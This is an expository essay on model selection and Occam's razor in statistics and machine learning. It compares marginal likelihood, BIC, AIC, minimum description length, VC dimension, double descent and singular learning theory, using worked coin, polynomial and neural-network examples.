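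### How much the answer depends on the prior

Suppose we think a tossed coin is unlikely to be very lopsided, and choose a prior for the bias that is uniform between 0.4 and 0.8. The posterior hardly changes, because the data had already ruled out nearly everything outside that range. But the prior is now 0.4 wide instead of 1, so the Occam factor is 2.5 times as large, and the same 60 heads now favour the biased coin by about 2.3 to 1 instead of favouring the fair one.

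Critics of Bayesian model comparison object that the penalty comes from the analyst's choice of prior and not from the data. That choice matters much less for estimating a parameter, since after 100 tosses both priors put the probability of another head at about 0.60. The problem is worse for parameters with no natural limits. If an analyst widens a uniform prior for a slope from ±10 to ±1,000, the fitted line will stay almost the same, but the model's marginal likelihood will fall by a factor of 100. She can make the simpler model win, whatever the data, by widening the prior far enough. The marginal likelihood has no meaning under an improper prior, which spreads belief evenly over an infinite range, and MacKay insists on proper priors for model comparison.

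MacKay replies that nobody can draw inferences without assumptions, and that a Bayesian at least has to state them. Changing the details of the prior changes the size of the Occam factor, but the factor will still usually penalise a model with many more possibilities. Also, "the bias could be anything" and "the bias is between 0.4 and 0.8" are different hypotheses that predict different results, so the same data can reasonably support them to different degrees.

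I think this reply works well when the evidence is strong. With 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the data would favour the biased coin by about 22 million to 1 under the wide prior and 54 million to 1 under the narrow one, and the difference wouldn't matter. The reply works less well for close cases, such as 60 heads in 100, where the data don't settle the question. No prior could make them favour the biased coin by more than 7.5 to 1, which is the ratio for someone who was certain beforehand that the probability of heads was 0.6.

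Lotfi and colleagues raise a different objection, that the marginal likelihood is the wrong measure for someone who wants to predict. It is the probability the model gave the data before being fitted to any of them. This equals the product of the probabilities the model gives each observation based on the ones before it. With the uniform prior, the biased-coin model gives the first head a probability of 1/2, and after h heads in t tosses it gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(t + 2). The early predictions are erratic because they are based on so few tosses, and they count as much as the later ones. MacKay points out that leave-one-out cross-validation uses only the last prediction in the series, averaged over different orderings of the data.

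A vague prior can therefore give a model a poor marginal likelihood even if the model predicts very well once it has seen the data. For example, the two priors for the coin give marginal likelihoods that differ by a factor of 2.5, but practically identical predictions for toss 101. Lotfi and colleagues report that for trained neural networks the marginal likelihood can be negatively correlated with accuracy on new data. They propose dropping the early predictions and scoring only the later data given the earlier data, which brings the score closer to both predictive accuracy and cross-validation. They still consider the full marginal likelihood a good way to test fixed hypotheses, such as the theories about Mercury.

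### From the marginal likelihood to BIC

The integral in the marginal likelihood is often hard to compute, and many analysts would rather not specify a prior for every parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, is an approximation that avoids both tasks.

In large samples, the posterior for a regular model is close to a normal distribution around the best-fitting values. Its width in each direction shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of data points, while the prior keeps the same width. With k parameters the Occam factor is therefore a constant times n to the power −k/2, and taking logarithms gives

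ln P(data | model) ≈ maximised log-likelihood − (k/2) ln n + constant

The log-likelihood grows in proportion to n and the penalty grows with ln n, so in a large enough sample the constant matters little. Dropping it and multiplying by −2 gives

BIC = −2 × (maximised log-likelihood) + k ln n

Lower scores are better, as with AIC. Each parameter adds ln n to the score instead of AIC's 2, which is a heavier penalty in any sample of eight or more observations.

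Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives the constant that BIC leaves out. It depends on the prior density at the best-fitting values and on how sharply each observation constrains the parameters. For the coin with the uniform prior, including the constant reproduces the exact result of 1.1 to 1 in favour of the fair coin, while BIC gives 1.3 to 1. The constant would be zero for a normal prior centred on the best-fitting values and carrying about as much information as a single observation, so BIC implicitly assumes this prior. Grünwald warns that BIC often works poorly in practice because the terms it ignores can be important.

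For the three polynomials, n is 100 and ln n is 4.6.

| Model | k | n ln(RSS/n) | k ln n | BIC | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3 | 7.7 | 13.8 | 21.5 | 13.7 |
| Cubic | 5 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 10.0 |
| Degree nine | 11 | −8.3 | 50.7 | 42.3 | 13.7 |

An experimenter who uses BIC should choose the straight line, whereas she chose the cubic using AIC. The cubic's two extra parameters improve the fit by 7.7, which is more than the AIC penalty of 4 but less than the BIC penalty of 9.2.

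The line has only a small lead over the cubic, but its lead over degree nine is much harder to overturn. Aho (2017) notes that raising e to half the difference between two BIC scores approximates a Bayes factor. Here that gives about 2.1 to 1 for the line over the cubic and 33,000 to 1 for the line over degree nine. If the line's residual sum of squares had been 110 instead of 108, the cubic would have scored better. The cubic would also be favoured if the experimenter had good reason to use priors half as wide for its two extra coefficients, because that would multiply its marginal likelihood by four.

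### Describing the data in as few bits as possible

The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 onwards, is based on the idea that any regularity in data makes a shorter description of them possible. Chris Wallace and David Boulton had proposed a similar method, minimum message length, in 1968.

In its simplest form, the sender of a message uses a two-part code. She first states a hypothesis H and then describes the data D with its help, and she chooses the hypothesis that makes the total shortest:

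total length = L(H) + L(D | H)

The first part is the penalty for complexity, and the second part is short when the hypothesis fits well. An efficient code uses −log₂ P bits for an outcome with probability P, so the length of the second part is the negative log-likelihood in bits.

A code designed for a fair coin uses one bit per toss, so 100 tosses take 100 bits. With a code designed for a 0.6 probability of heads, 60 heads and 40 tails take 97.1 bits, but the sender must also tell the receiver that probability. She can do this by sending its number in a list of possible values they agreed on beforehand.

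| Values on the list | Bits for the bias | Bits for the tosses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only (fair coin) | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.00, 0.01, … 1.00 | 6.7 | 97.1 | 103.8 |
| 0.0, 0.1, … 1.0 | 3.5 | 97.1 | 100.6 |
| 0.4, 0.5, … 0.8 | 2.3 | 97.1 | 99.4 |

The list in steps of 0.01 is more precise than it needs to be, since 100 tosses are too few to distinguish a bias of 0.60 from one of 0.61. The coarser list saves more than three bits. Rounding can lengthen the second part if the best value falls between two entries, but with 65 heads, for example, rounding the bias to 0.6 adds only 0.8 bits. The best spacing is proportional to 1/√n, as is the width of the posterior. The number of entries then grows as √n, so each parameter takes about ½ log₂ n bits to state. This is BIC's penalty in different units, and Rissanen derived it in the same year that Schwarz derived BIC.

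Codes for hypotheses correspond exactly to Bayesian priors. A receiver can decode a message without ambiguity only if the sum of 2^(−L) over all codewords is at most one, where L is a codeword's length in bits, so short codewords must be scarce. A code for hypotheses therefore defines a prior probability of 2^(−L(H)) for each hypothesis H, and a prior defines a code. The shorter list in the table corresponds to the narrow prior and reverses the result in the same way.

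The objection about priors also applies to codes. The sender can give any hypothesis a short description by changing the code. She must fix the code before seeing the data, or she could agree with the receiver that "1" stands for the exact sequence of tosses that occurred. Fixing it in advance prevents this kind of cheating, but she can still choose among many codes.

One response is to use a general-purpose programming language as the code and to measure a hypothesis by the shortest program that expresses it. The shortest programs in any two such languages differ in length by at most a constant, however much data there is. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) similarly defines a universal class of two-part codes whose minimum description lengths differ by at most an additive constant. But the constant may be large. The line beats the cubic by only about one bit on BIC,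 so a constant of even a few bits could reverse the choice. Also, no program can find the shortest program for every set of data.

Grünwald prefers a different response, which he calls refined minimum description length. Instead of stating a hypothesis, the sender encodes the data with a single code for the whole model. She picks the code with the smallest worst-case excess in length over the best-fitting hypothesis. For 100 tosses that excess is about 3.7 bits, the logarithm of 13, which can be interpreted as the number of biases that 100 tosses can distinguish. The total is 100.8 bits, so the fair coin wins narrowly, and nobody had to choose a list. But for the polynomials, the smallest worst-case excess is infinite unless the analyst limits the range of the coefficients or uses a substitute code, so some arbitrariness returns.

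Parameter lists become awkward for neural networks, which can have billions of weights. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) instead use a prequential code, in which the sender transmits the data in blocks and encodes each block with a network trained on the earlier ones. The receiver can repeat the training after each block, so the sender never transmits any weights. They measure complexity as the number of extra bits this code takes compared with encoding all the data with the final network. In their experiments on two standard sets of labelled images, that number correlated above 0.9 with the gap between the networks' errors on training data and on new data.

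MacKay sees no advantage in description length over working with probabilities directly, although he finds it useful for teaching. Grünwald rejects the claim that description length is just Bayesian inference. A strict Bayesian who puts a prior on a set of models is saying that one of them is true, which is awkward when she knows they are all false. In a code, the same numbers are used only to keep messages short. The two approaches still give similar answers in most ordinary problems, so the dispute is mainly about how to interpret them.

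### Why AIC and BIC disagree

AIC and BIC also disagree about the coin. Letting the bias vary raises twice the log-likelihood by 4.0, which is more than AIC's penalty of 2 but less than BIC's penalty of 4.6, so AIC favours the biased coin and BIC the fair one.

AIC and BIC give different answers because AIC estimates predictive accuracy, while BIC approximates the probability of the data under the model as a whole, which bears on whether the model is true.

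If the true model is among a fixed list of candidates, the probability that BIC selects it approaches one as data accumulate, a property statisticians call consistency. Omitting a parameter that matters worsens the fit by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of data points, n, so it eventually outweighs BIC's penalty of ln n per parameter. Adding a superfluous parameter improves twice the log-likelihood by a random amount that does not grow with n. The chance that this improvement exceeds BIC's penalty is about 3 percent with 100 points and 0.2 percent with 10,000, whereas under AIC it stays at 16 percent.

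Now suppose that no candidate is true, because the real curve is an exponential and the candidates are polynomials. Higher degrees approximate the exponential better, and more data make it possible to estimate more coefficients, so the best degree for prediction rises as data accumulate. The degree AIC selects rises with it, and AIC still predicts about as well as the best candidate. BIC also selects higher degrees with more data, but they tend to be too low, so it predicts less accurately.

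Yang (2006) warns that the familiar view that BIC suits simple truths and AIC suits complicated ones is far too simple, even for a regression with a single slope. *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* (Findley, 1991) describes pairs of regression models in which the larger model predicts a fresh copy of the data better, but BIC almost always selects the smaller one in large samples. In these examples the larger model's advantage in fit stays bounded, so BIC's penalty, which grows without limit as the sample grows, eventually exceeds it.

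No criterion can fully combine the strengths of AIC and BIC. In *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, Yang (2005) proved that in regression, no consistent criterion, such as BIC, can match AIC in making the worst-case prediction error shrink at the fastest possible rate as data accumulate.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose an analyst is unsure whether to include a coefficient whose true value is d times the standard error of its estimate. With n data points and noise variance s, including the coefficient adds s/n to the expected error, and leaving it out adds d²s/n. An analyst who uses AIC includes it when the estimate is more than about 1.4 standard errors from zero. With BIC the threshold is the square root of ln n, which is 2.1 for 100 points and 3.7 for a million. If d is 3 and there are a million points, an analyst who uses BIC will leave the coefficient out about three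 times in four, which adds 9s/n to the expected error instead of s/n.

Any criterion that is certain to reject a useless coefficient in the long run needs a threshold that rises without limit. Some coefficient will then always fall just below the threshold, and omitting it will add many times s/n to the error. BIC eventually includes a coefficient of fixed size, because d grows with the square root of n, but at every sample size it would wrongly omit a coefficient of some other size.

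Yang's theorem concerns the worst case, so some compromise is still possible. *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) argues that if the data can show whether one of the candidates is essentially correct, an analyst can use the data to choose between BIC and AIC and, in large samples, predict about as well as the best candidate in either situation. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the guarantee holds for each fixed truth but not uniformly over all possible truths. The losses in the theorem can also be tiny in absolute terms. With a million data points, 9s/n is less than a hundred-thousandth of the noise variance.

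*Bayes not Bust!* (Dowe, Gardner and Oppy, 2006) replies to Forster and Sober's case for AIC. It argues that finding the most probable theory is at least as important a goal as predictive accuracy, and recommends minimum message length for it. In some problems, each new batch of data brings new parameters, so the amount of data per parameter never grows. Dowe and colleagues argue that aiming for predictive accuracy in such problems can lead to estimates that stay wrong however much data arrives. They also compared the two methods on tests they chose themselves, and report that minimum message length beat AIC in every one.

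The experimenter can use her scores without settling this dispute. If she wants to predict pressures, the cubic is the better choice, because two unnecessary coefficients would add about 0.02 to her expected error, while leaving out the bend would add an estimated 0.06. If she wants to announce that the true relation is curved, BIC gives her a good reason to wait for more data. If she collected another 100 points and found the same average errors, the cubic would have the better BIC score by about 4.8.

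### Averaging instead of choosing

The analyst could also average the predictions of all three polynomials, weighting each by its model's posterior probability. MacKay points out that an ideal Bayesian prediction averages over models in this way rather than selecting one. If the polynomials start out equally probable, their BIC scores give weights of about 0.68 for the line, 0.32 for the cubic and almost zero for degree nine. If the line predicts a pressure of 10 at some temperature and the cubic predicts 11, the averaged prediction is about 10.3.

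Averaging works best when the models' scores are close. A slight change in the data can then switch the selected model from the line to the cubic and make the prediction jump, but it would move the average only a little. The squared error of an average is never greater than the weighted average of the models' squared errors, although it can be greater than the best model's.

The weights depend on the same choices as the scores. Some analysts calculate them from AIC instead, which here would give about 0.76 to the cubic and 0.12 to each of the others. Bayesian weights also rest on the assumption that one of the models is true. As data accumulate, a single model usually gets nearly all the weight, and averaging becomes almost the same as selecting. This helps explain another part of Yang's 2005 result, that Bayesian model averaging cannot achieve the best worst-case rate for prediction either.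 A coefficient slightly too small to pass BIC's threshold gets a small weight instead of being left out, but most of its effect is still lost.

An average is also less useful to someone who wants to understand the gas in the pot. The average of a line and a cubic is another cubic, with about a third of the original cubic's bend, and it matches neither fitted model. It may predict well, but the experimenter has only the weights to judge whether the true relation is straight, and they give odds of about two to one in favour of the line.

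## Is the number of parameters a good measure of complexity?

AIC and BIC both add a penalty for each parameter. This works well for polynomials, where every extra coefficient makes the curve more flexible. It works less well when the number of parameters depends on how someone writes the model down, or when one parameter can add as much flexibility as many. Neural networks raise a further difficulty, because many have more parameters than data points and still predict new data accurately.

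### The same lines with three parameters or one

The straight-line model y = a + bx has two parameters. Writing it as y = a + (b + c)x adds a third but leaves the lines, the best fit and every prediction unchanged. An analyst who mechanically counted the third parameter would add 2 to the AIC score and, with 100 data points, 4.6 to the BIC score. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, notes that philosophers have long known about this weakness of parameter counting.

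If b and c appear in a model only as the sum b + c, the data can determine only that sum, so c is obviously redundant. Redundancy is harder to see in a neural network. Many networks are built from units that pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling all the weights that lead into such a unit and halving those that lead out of it does not change the network's output.

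The number of parameters can also be reduced. If a is 3.14159 and b is 2.71828, alternating their digits gives 32.1741185298, from which anyone can recover both. With some bookkeeping for signs and large numbers, one parameter can pick out any straight line. The theory behind AIC and BIC no longer applies to this version, because the likelihood jumps as the merged number changes and has no smooth peak. That rules out the trick, but it also means the parameter count is meaningful only for some ways of writing a model.

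### A single parameter that can match any labels

Suppose we want to sort points on a line into two classes, plus and minus. The hypotheses are the curves sin(ax), each of which labels a point plus wherever the curve is positive. The only parameter is a, which sets how fast the curve oscillates.

A model with one parameter, a, that labels each point x by the sign of sin(ax) can label the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 in all eight possible ways. To find a, we start with 1, add 10 if the first point should be minus, 100 if the second should, and 1,000 if the third should, and multiply the total by π. For the labels plus, minus, plus, this gives a = 101π. The curve's values are sin(10.1π), sin(1.01π) and sin(0.101π), which are positive, negative and positive. The same method works for 0.0001 and any number of further points, each a tenth of the one before.

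The sine model can label any number of points in all possible ways with its single parameter, a, but only if the points are suitably placed. For example, no value of a gives the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 the labels plus, plus, minus, plus. The model has this flexibility because a real number can have any number of digits, and a needs about one digit for each point it labels. A straight line in the plane needs at least two parameters, yet it cannot label even four points in all possible ways, wherever they are placed.

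### Counting patterns instead of parameters

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proposed a measure of capacity that depends on which labellings a class of hypotheses can produce. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of assigning one of two labels to each point, some hypothesis in the class gives exactly those labels. The class's VC dimension is the size of the largest set it can shatter.

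Straight lines in the plane, where points on one side are plus and points on the other are minus, have a VC dimension of 3. Three points that form a triangle can be labelled in eight ways, and a line can separate the pluses from the minuses in each. Any four points can be labelled so that no line can separate the pluses from the minuses. If the points are the corners of a four-sided figure, we can label one pair of opposite corners plus and the other pair minus. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, we can give it a different label from theirs. The sine model has an infinite VC dimension, since it shatters sets of every size.

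A finite VC dimension limits how much a class of classifiers can benefit from the kind of luck that gave the best coin-guessing classifier its high score. Lines can produce at most 9,902 of the about 10³⁰ possible labellings of 100 points, so a line would fit very few random patterns well.

The resulting error bound has the form

true error ≤ training error + c√((d + ln(1/δ))/n)

where d is the VC dimension, n is the number of examples and c is a constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, it holds for every hypothesis in the class at once, whatever source the examples come from, provided that they are independent. For lines and a δ of 0.05, the square root is 0.24 with 100 examples and 0.024 with 10,000. If d is larger than n, the square root is more than 1, and with a constant of 1 or more the bound tells us nothing, since no error rate can exceed 1.

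Rewriting the hypotheses with more or fewer parameters doesn't change which labellings they can produce, so it doesn't change the VC dimension. Sterkenburg therefore considers capacity a sounder measure of simplicity than the number of parameters.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether capacity could explain why neural networks predict well. They trained several kinds of network on the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with random labels. The results below are for training without the usual measures against overfitting, such as penalising large weights or adding cropped copies of the images.

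| Network | Parameters | New images correct, true labels | Training images correct, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% |
| Three plain layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% |
| One plain layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to the accuracies in the third column. The network with three plain layers has the most parameters and gets about half the new images right, while Inception has slightly fewer and gets 86 percent right. Stronger evidence comes from training Inception on true and random labels. It fits both perfectly, but gets 86 percent of new images right after training on true labels and about 10 percent, the rate for guessing, after training on random ones. The number of parameters and the VC dimension are the same in both cases, so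 neither can explain the difference.

The experiments do not refute the theorem behind the error bound. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out that the guarantee requires low capacity, and that a class without the guarantee may still predict well on particular kinds of data. They also show why no bound of this kind could work for networks that fit noisy data perfectly. If even the best possible classifier is wrong 10 percent of the time, a network with no training errors has a gap of at least 10 percentage points between its error rates on training data and new data, however many examples it has seen.

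Zhang and colleagues concluded that the classical account cannot explain how well networks predict. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues still hold that networks generalise better than classical approaches can guarantee or explain.

### How test error can fall a second time

Researchers usually expect error on new data to fall as a model grows, then rise because of overfitting. In some cases, including least squares regression, the error falls again as the model grows further, a pattern called double descent.

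Suppose the model is correct, the inputs are independent and normally distributed, and there are p coefficients, n data points and noise with variance s. By the formula given earlier, fitting the noise in the sample adds sp/(n − p − 1) to the expected error at new inputs. This grows without limit as p approaches n. When there are nearly as many coefficients as points, some combination of inputs usually hardly varies in the sample, so the fit needs a huge coefficient on that combination to match the noise. When p equals n, only one choice of coefficients passes through every point, and those coefficients may be very large.

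When p is larger than n, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly, so least squares needs an extra rule to pick one. A common rule is to choose the coefficients with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). The noise then adds sn/(p − n − 1) to the error, which falls as p increases. For 100 points and a noise variance of 1, the added error is as follows.

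| Coefficients | Error added by the old noise |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

More coefficients can reduce the error that comes from fitting noise. With a single data point, a noise of 1 and p inputs each of about size 1, the smallest-norm solution spreads the fit to the noise across all the inputs, so each gets a coefficient of about 1/p, positive or negative. Together these coefficients reproduce the noise exactly at that point. At an unrelated new point their contributions mostly cancel, leaving a squared error of only about 1/p.

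Training can select the perfect fit with the smallest norm even when no one programs it to. Zhang and colleagues show this for linear models trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the coefficients to reduce the error. If the coefficients start at zero, each adjustment adds some multiple of the training inputs, so the solution is always a combination of those inputs. Only one perfect fit has that form, and it has the smallest norm.

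Belkin, Hsu and colleagues made double descent widely known with *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018). They fitted sums of waves of random frequencies to 10,000 images of handwritten digits, adjusting only the coefficient of each wave. As they added waves, the test error first fell and then rose, as usual. At 10,000 waves, the fit became perfect, but the predictions were no better than guesses. As they added more, the norm of the coefficients shrank and the test error fell below its previous minimum. They found a similar curve for a neural network with one hidden layer trained on 4,000 digits. Its test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, or ten per image, because the network had to match ten outputs for each image.

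Belkin and colleagues' explanation is that a larger model contains more perfect fits, some of them smoother than any available in a smaller model. In one illustration with ten data points, increasing the number of parameters from 40 to 4,000 reduced the norm of the perfect fit from about 695 to about 159 and made the curve visibly smoother. They call choosing the smoothest perfect fit a form of Ockham's razor.

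*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) describes earlier experiments and theory that found double descent in linear classifiers. The effect can be avoided in some settings. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019) cites a proof by Hastie and colleagues that the second descent disappears from linear regression if the analyst adds an optimally chosen penalty on large coefficients. The penalty allows the fit to miss the points slightly, and the peak that precedes the second descent no longer occurs.

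The second descent also doesn't guarantee a low error. The table covers only the error due to noise, but a smallest-norm fit can also miss much of the true pattern. If that pattern is spread evenly over 1,000 independent inputs, a fit to 100 points will miss about 90 percent of its variance. In the experiments by Belkin and colleagues, large models predicted well because smooth functions suited the data. They also note that many networks have too few parameters to fit their training data perfectly. They estimate that a perfect fit to a million images in 1,000 classes would require about a billion parameters, so the usual trade-off may still apply to smaller networks.

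### Were the parameters miscounted?

*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) argues that the error curve descends twice only because its horizontal axis combines two ways of adding parameters. The clearest case is decision trees, which divide the data into groups, called leaves, and predict the average response in each. Belkin and colleagues first increased the number of leaves in a single tree. Once the tree could grow no further, they averaged more and more full-sized trees. Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. As they added leaves, the error either fell and then rose or simply fell. Adding trees only reduced it. They could move or remove the peak between the two descents by switching from adding leaves to adding trees earlier or later.

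A similar switch occurs in linear regression. Curth and colleagues prove that when p is larger than n, the smallest-norm fit is the same as a two-step procedure. The first step condenses the p inputs into n combinations without using the responses, and the second fits n coefficients to those combinations by ordinary least squares. Adding inputs beyond n therefore improves the combinations, while the number of fitted coefficients stays at n.

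One proposed alternative is to count effective parameters. This count applies to methods that predict with a weighted sum of the training responses. It equals the number of training points times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over the inputs where predictions are made. With 100 training points, a method that always predicts the average response gives each point a weight of 1/100, so its count is 1. A method that copies the response of the nearest training point has a count of 100, and one that averages the nearest five has a count of 20.

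The effective number of parameters also measures how much of the noise in the old data gets into new predictions, so it equals the added error in the table times 100. Fits with 10 and 1,000 coefficients both have about 11 effective parameters. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against effective parameters for trees, boosting (which adds trees one after another to correct earlier errors) and linear regression, the second descent disappeared and each curve again had a single minimum.

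The effective number of parameters has to be measured at new inputs. At the training inputs, every perfect fit reproduces the training responses, so the effective number is always n, the number of observations, and the expected squared error on fresh responses is always 2s, where s is the noise variance. Statisticians who measured error at the training inputs, as Mallows's Cp does, therefore could not have seen a second descent, in which error falls again as parameters are added beyond n.

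This account works well for the methods it covers, but an analyst can't use it to tell in advance which large models will predict well, because the weights must be known before the effective parameters can be counted. The count also measures only sensitivity to noise, so a method that ignored the data and always predicted zero would have no effective parameters, even though it might be badly wrong. Curth and colleagues leave open whether the same approach would explain double descent in deep neural networks.

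### Preferring simple functions without forbidding complex ones

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that these results don't require a new theory. In his view, a model can avoid overfitting without excluding complicated functions, as long as the fitting method favors simple ones when they fit equally well. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias.

His example is a high-degree polynomial with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power of x it multiplies. If the data lie on a straight line, the fit is close to a straight line, because the higher terms are penalized more heavily and aren't needed. If the data are pure noise, the polynomial can still bend enough to fit them. He compared a 15th-degree polynomial of this kind with an ordinary quadratic and an ordinary 15th-degree polynomial on three problems with various amounts of data. It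 predicted at least as well as both every time. An analyst who counted coefficients would have given the two 15th-degree polynomials the same penalty for complexity.

Wilson also cites an error bound that doesn't depend on the size of the class. If each hypothesis has a description L bits long in a code fixed beforehand, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

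With 50,000 images, the second term would be about 0.24 for a network that could be compressed to 8,000 bits. Storing all of Inception's 1.6 million parameters at 32 bits each would make the term about 19, which is too large to be useful, so the result depends on how far the trained network can be compressed. Wilson reports that one group compressed a network with millions of parameters far enough to guarantee an error of at most 16.6 percent on CIFAR-10, with 95 percent confidence. He also reports that, after training, larger networks often compress to smaller files than small networks do.

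Unlike the VC dimension, this bound depends on whether the labels are true or random. Describing 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, so any network that reproduces them needs a description at least about that long. The second term is then at least about 1.07. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, the bound correctly gives no guarantee.

Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the bound doesn't explain why trained networks should be compressible. It holds for any code, including one in which every useful network has a long description, but it is informative only if the code suits the data. They know of no theorem that, without assuming such a code, connects an individual function's simplicity to accurate prediction as capacity theorems do for classes of functions.

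The smallest-norm rule also depends on how the data are described. Suppose a single data point has two inputs, both equal to 1, and a response of 2. The smallest-norm fit gives each input a coefficient of 1, so it predicts 1 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. If the second input is instead recorded in units ten times smaller, its value at the data point is 10. The smallest-norm fit then has coefficients of about 0.02 and 0.2, and it predicts only 0.02 in the same situation. Both fits match the data point exactly, and both are the simplest by the same rule. Wilson's preference for simple functions can therefore explain good predictions only if there is also some reason to think that the chosen description suits the problem.

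### Which functions a random network computes

Some of that preference may come from the structure of the networks. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied networks with seven binary inputs and one binary output. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs and so 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity by writing its 128 outputs in a row and estimating how far the row could be compressed. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones, and a function's probability fell roughly exponentially as its complexity increased.

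To test whether this preference causes good predictions, they varied its strength. With one kind of unit, they could weaken it by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution, which made complex functions more likely. They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked one at random did no better than chance. Networks with the strong preference predicted much better than those with the weak one when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

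Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weaker preference made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so complex functions still dominated. With the stronger preference, the two effects nearly cancelled, and a random network was about equally likely to have any level of complexity.

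They also compared a strict limit on complexity with a soft preference for simplicity. They discarded every function above a chosen level of complexity and trained the learners on 100 inputs. All the learners did best when the limit matched the complexity of the target. As the limit rose further, the random learner's errors increased steadily, but those of the network with the strong preference hardly changed, because it seldom chose complex functions anyway.

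These experiments are good evidence that the preference matters, because Mingard and colleagues varied it while keeping the task and the number of weights the same. However, seven-input functions are very different from photographs or text. The measure of complexity also depends on the order the outputs are written in, although other measures gave similar results. The poor results on complex targets show that the preference helps only when the target is simple in the relevant sense.

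### A learning coefficient in place of the count

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory keeps the Bayesian approach behind BIC but corrects its count of parameters. BIC's derivation assumes that the likelihood has a single rounded peak. In the three-parameter version of the straight line, all values of b and c with the right sum fit equally well, so the likelihood has a long ridge instead. Models like this, including neural networks, are called singular.

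We can correct the parameter count by measuring the share of parameter values that come within a small amount ε of the best achievable loss, where loss is the average negative log-likelihood on new data. In a regular model with k parameters, each parameter must be within about √ε of its best value, so the share is proportional to ε to the power k/2. With n observations, we can detect differences in loss of about 1/n. Setting ε to 1/n gives the Occam factor behind BIC's penalty of (k/2) ln n in units of log-likelihood.

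In a singular model, the share shrinks in proportion to ε to the power λ, apart from a slowly changing logarithmic factor, where λ is the learning coefficient. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that λ replaces k/2 in the penalty and is smaller than k/2 whenever the best parameter values form a curve or surface instead of isolated points. For the line with three parameters, λ is 1, the same as for the ordinary line with two, so the redundant parameter does not increase the penalty.

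The coefficient λ also depends on the true relation being modeled. A single unit of a neural network might compute a·tanh(bx), an S-shaped curve with two parameters. If the true relation is such a curve, the data determine both parameters and λ is 1. If the true relation is flat at zero, setting either parameter to zero fits it perfectly, whatever the other's value, and λ falls to 1/2. With 1,000 observations, the leading part of the penalty is 6.9 in the first case and 3.5 in the second, whereas BIC would apply 6.9 in both.

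According to *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), the same coefficient, λ, also sets the leading term in the error of Bayesian predictions, which is λ/n per observation. In a regular model with k parameters, this is k/(2n). Over n observations, that adds up to half a unit per parameter, the same as the loss on new data in the derivation of AIC.

For trained networks, researchers use the local learning coefficient, which measures the volume only around the solution that training found. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports a proof by Lau and colleagues that smooth changes of parameters leave this coefficient unchanged. It therefore avoids most of the problems caused by describing the same model with different parameters. The proof doesn't cover merging two parameters into one by alternating their digits, because that change isn't smooth.

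Mathematicians have found exact learning coefficients for only some models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) lists examples including mixture models, some small neural networks, and deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. For other networks, researchers estimate the coefficient by moving the weights at random near the trained solution, with a pull towards low loss, and measuring how much the loss rises on average. Directions in which the loss stays flat add nothing to the rise, so they don't count as complexity. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) reports that such estimates have detected differences in complexity between networks trained with different techniques, which counting weights could not do. But when the exact value is unknown, it is hard to tell whether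 the random movement has gone on long enough to give a reliable estimate, and tuning the procedure can take a lot of computation.

The theory also predicts when a Bayesian learner should accept a worse fit for the sake of simplicity. Suppose one solution has a coefficient of 5, and another has a coefficient of 10 but a loss lower by 0.01 per observation. With 1,000 observations, the better fit adds 10 units of log-likelihood, but the penalty for the extra complexity is about 35, so the learner favours the simpler solution. With 10,000, the better fit adds 100 and the penalty is about 46, so the learner favours the more complex solution. *Patterning* (2026) explains that if the two fit equally well, the learner favours the one with the lower coefficient. However, networks are normally trained by gradient descent, and *Math for AI safety* describes it as an open question whether the theory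 also predicts which solutions gradient descent will find.

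## Does simplicity point to truth or only help prediction?

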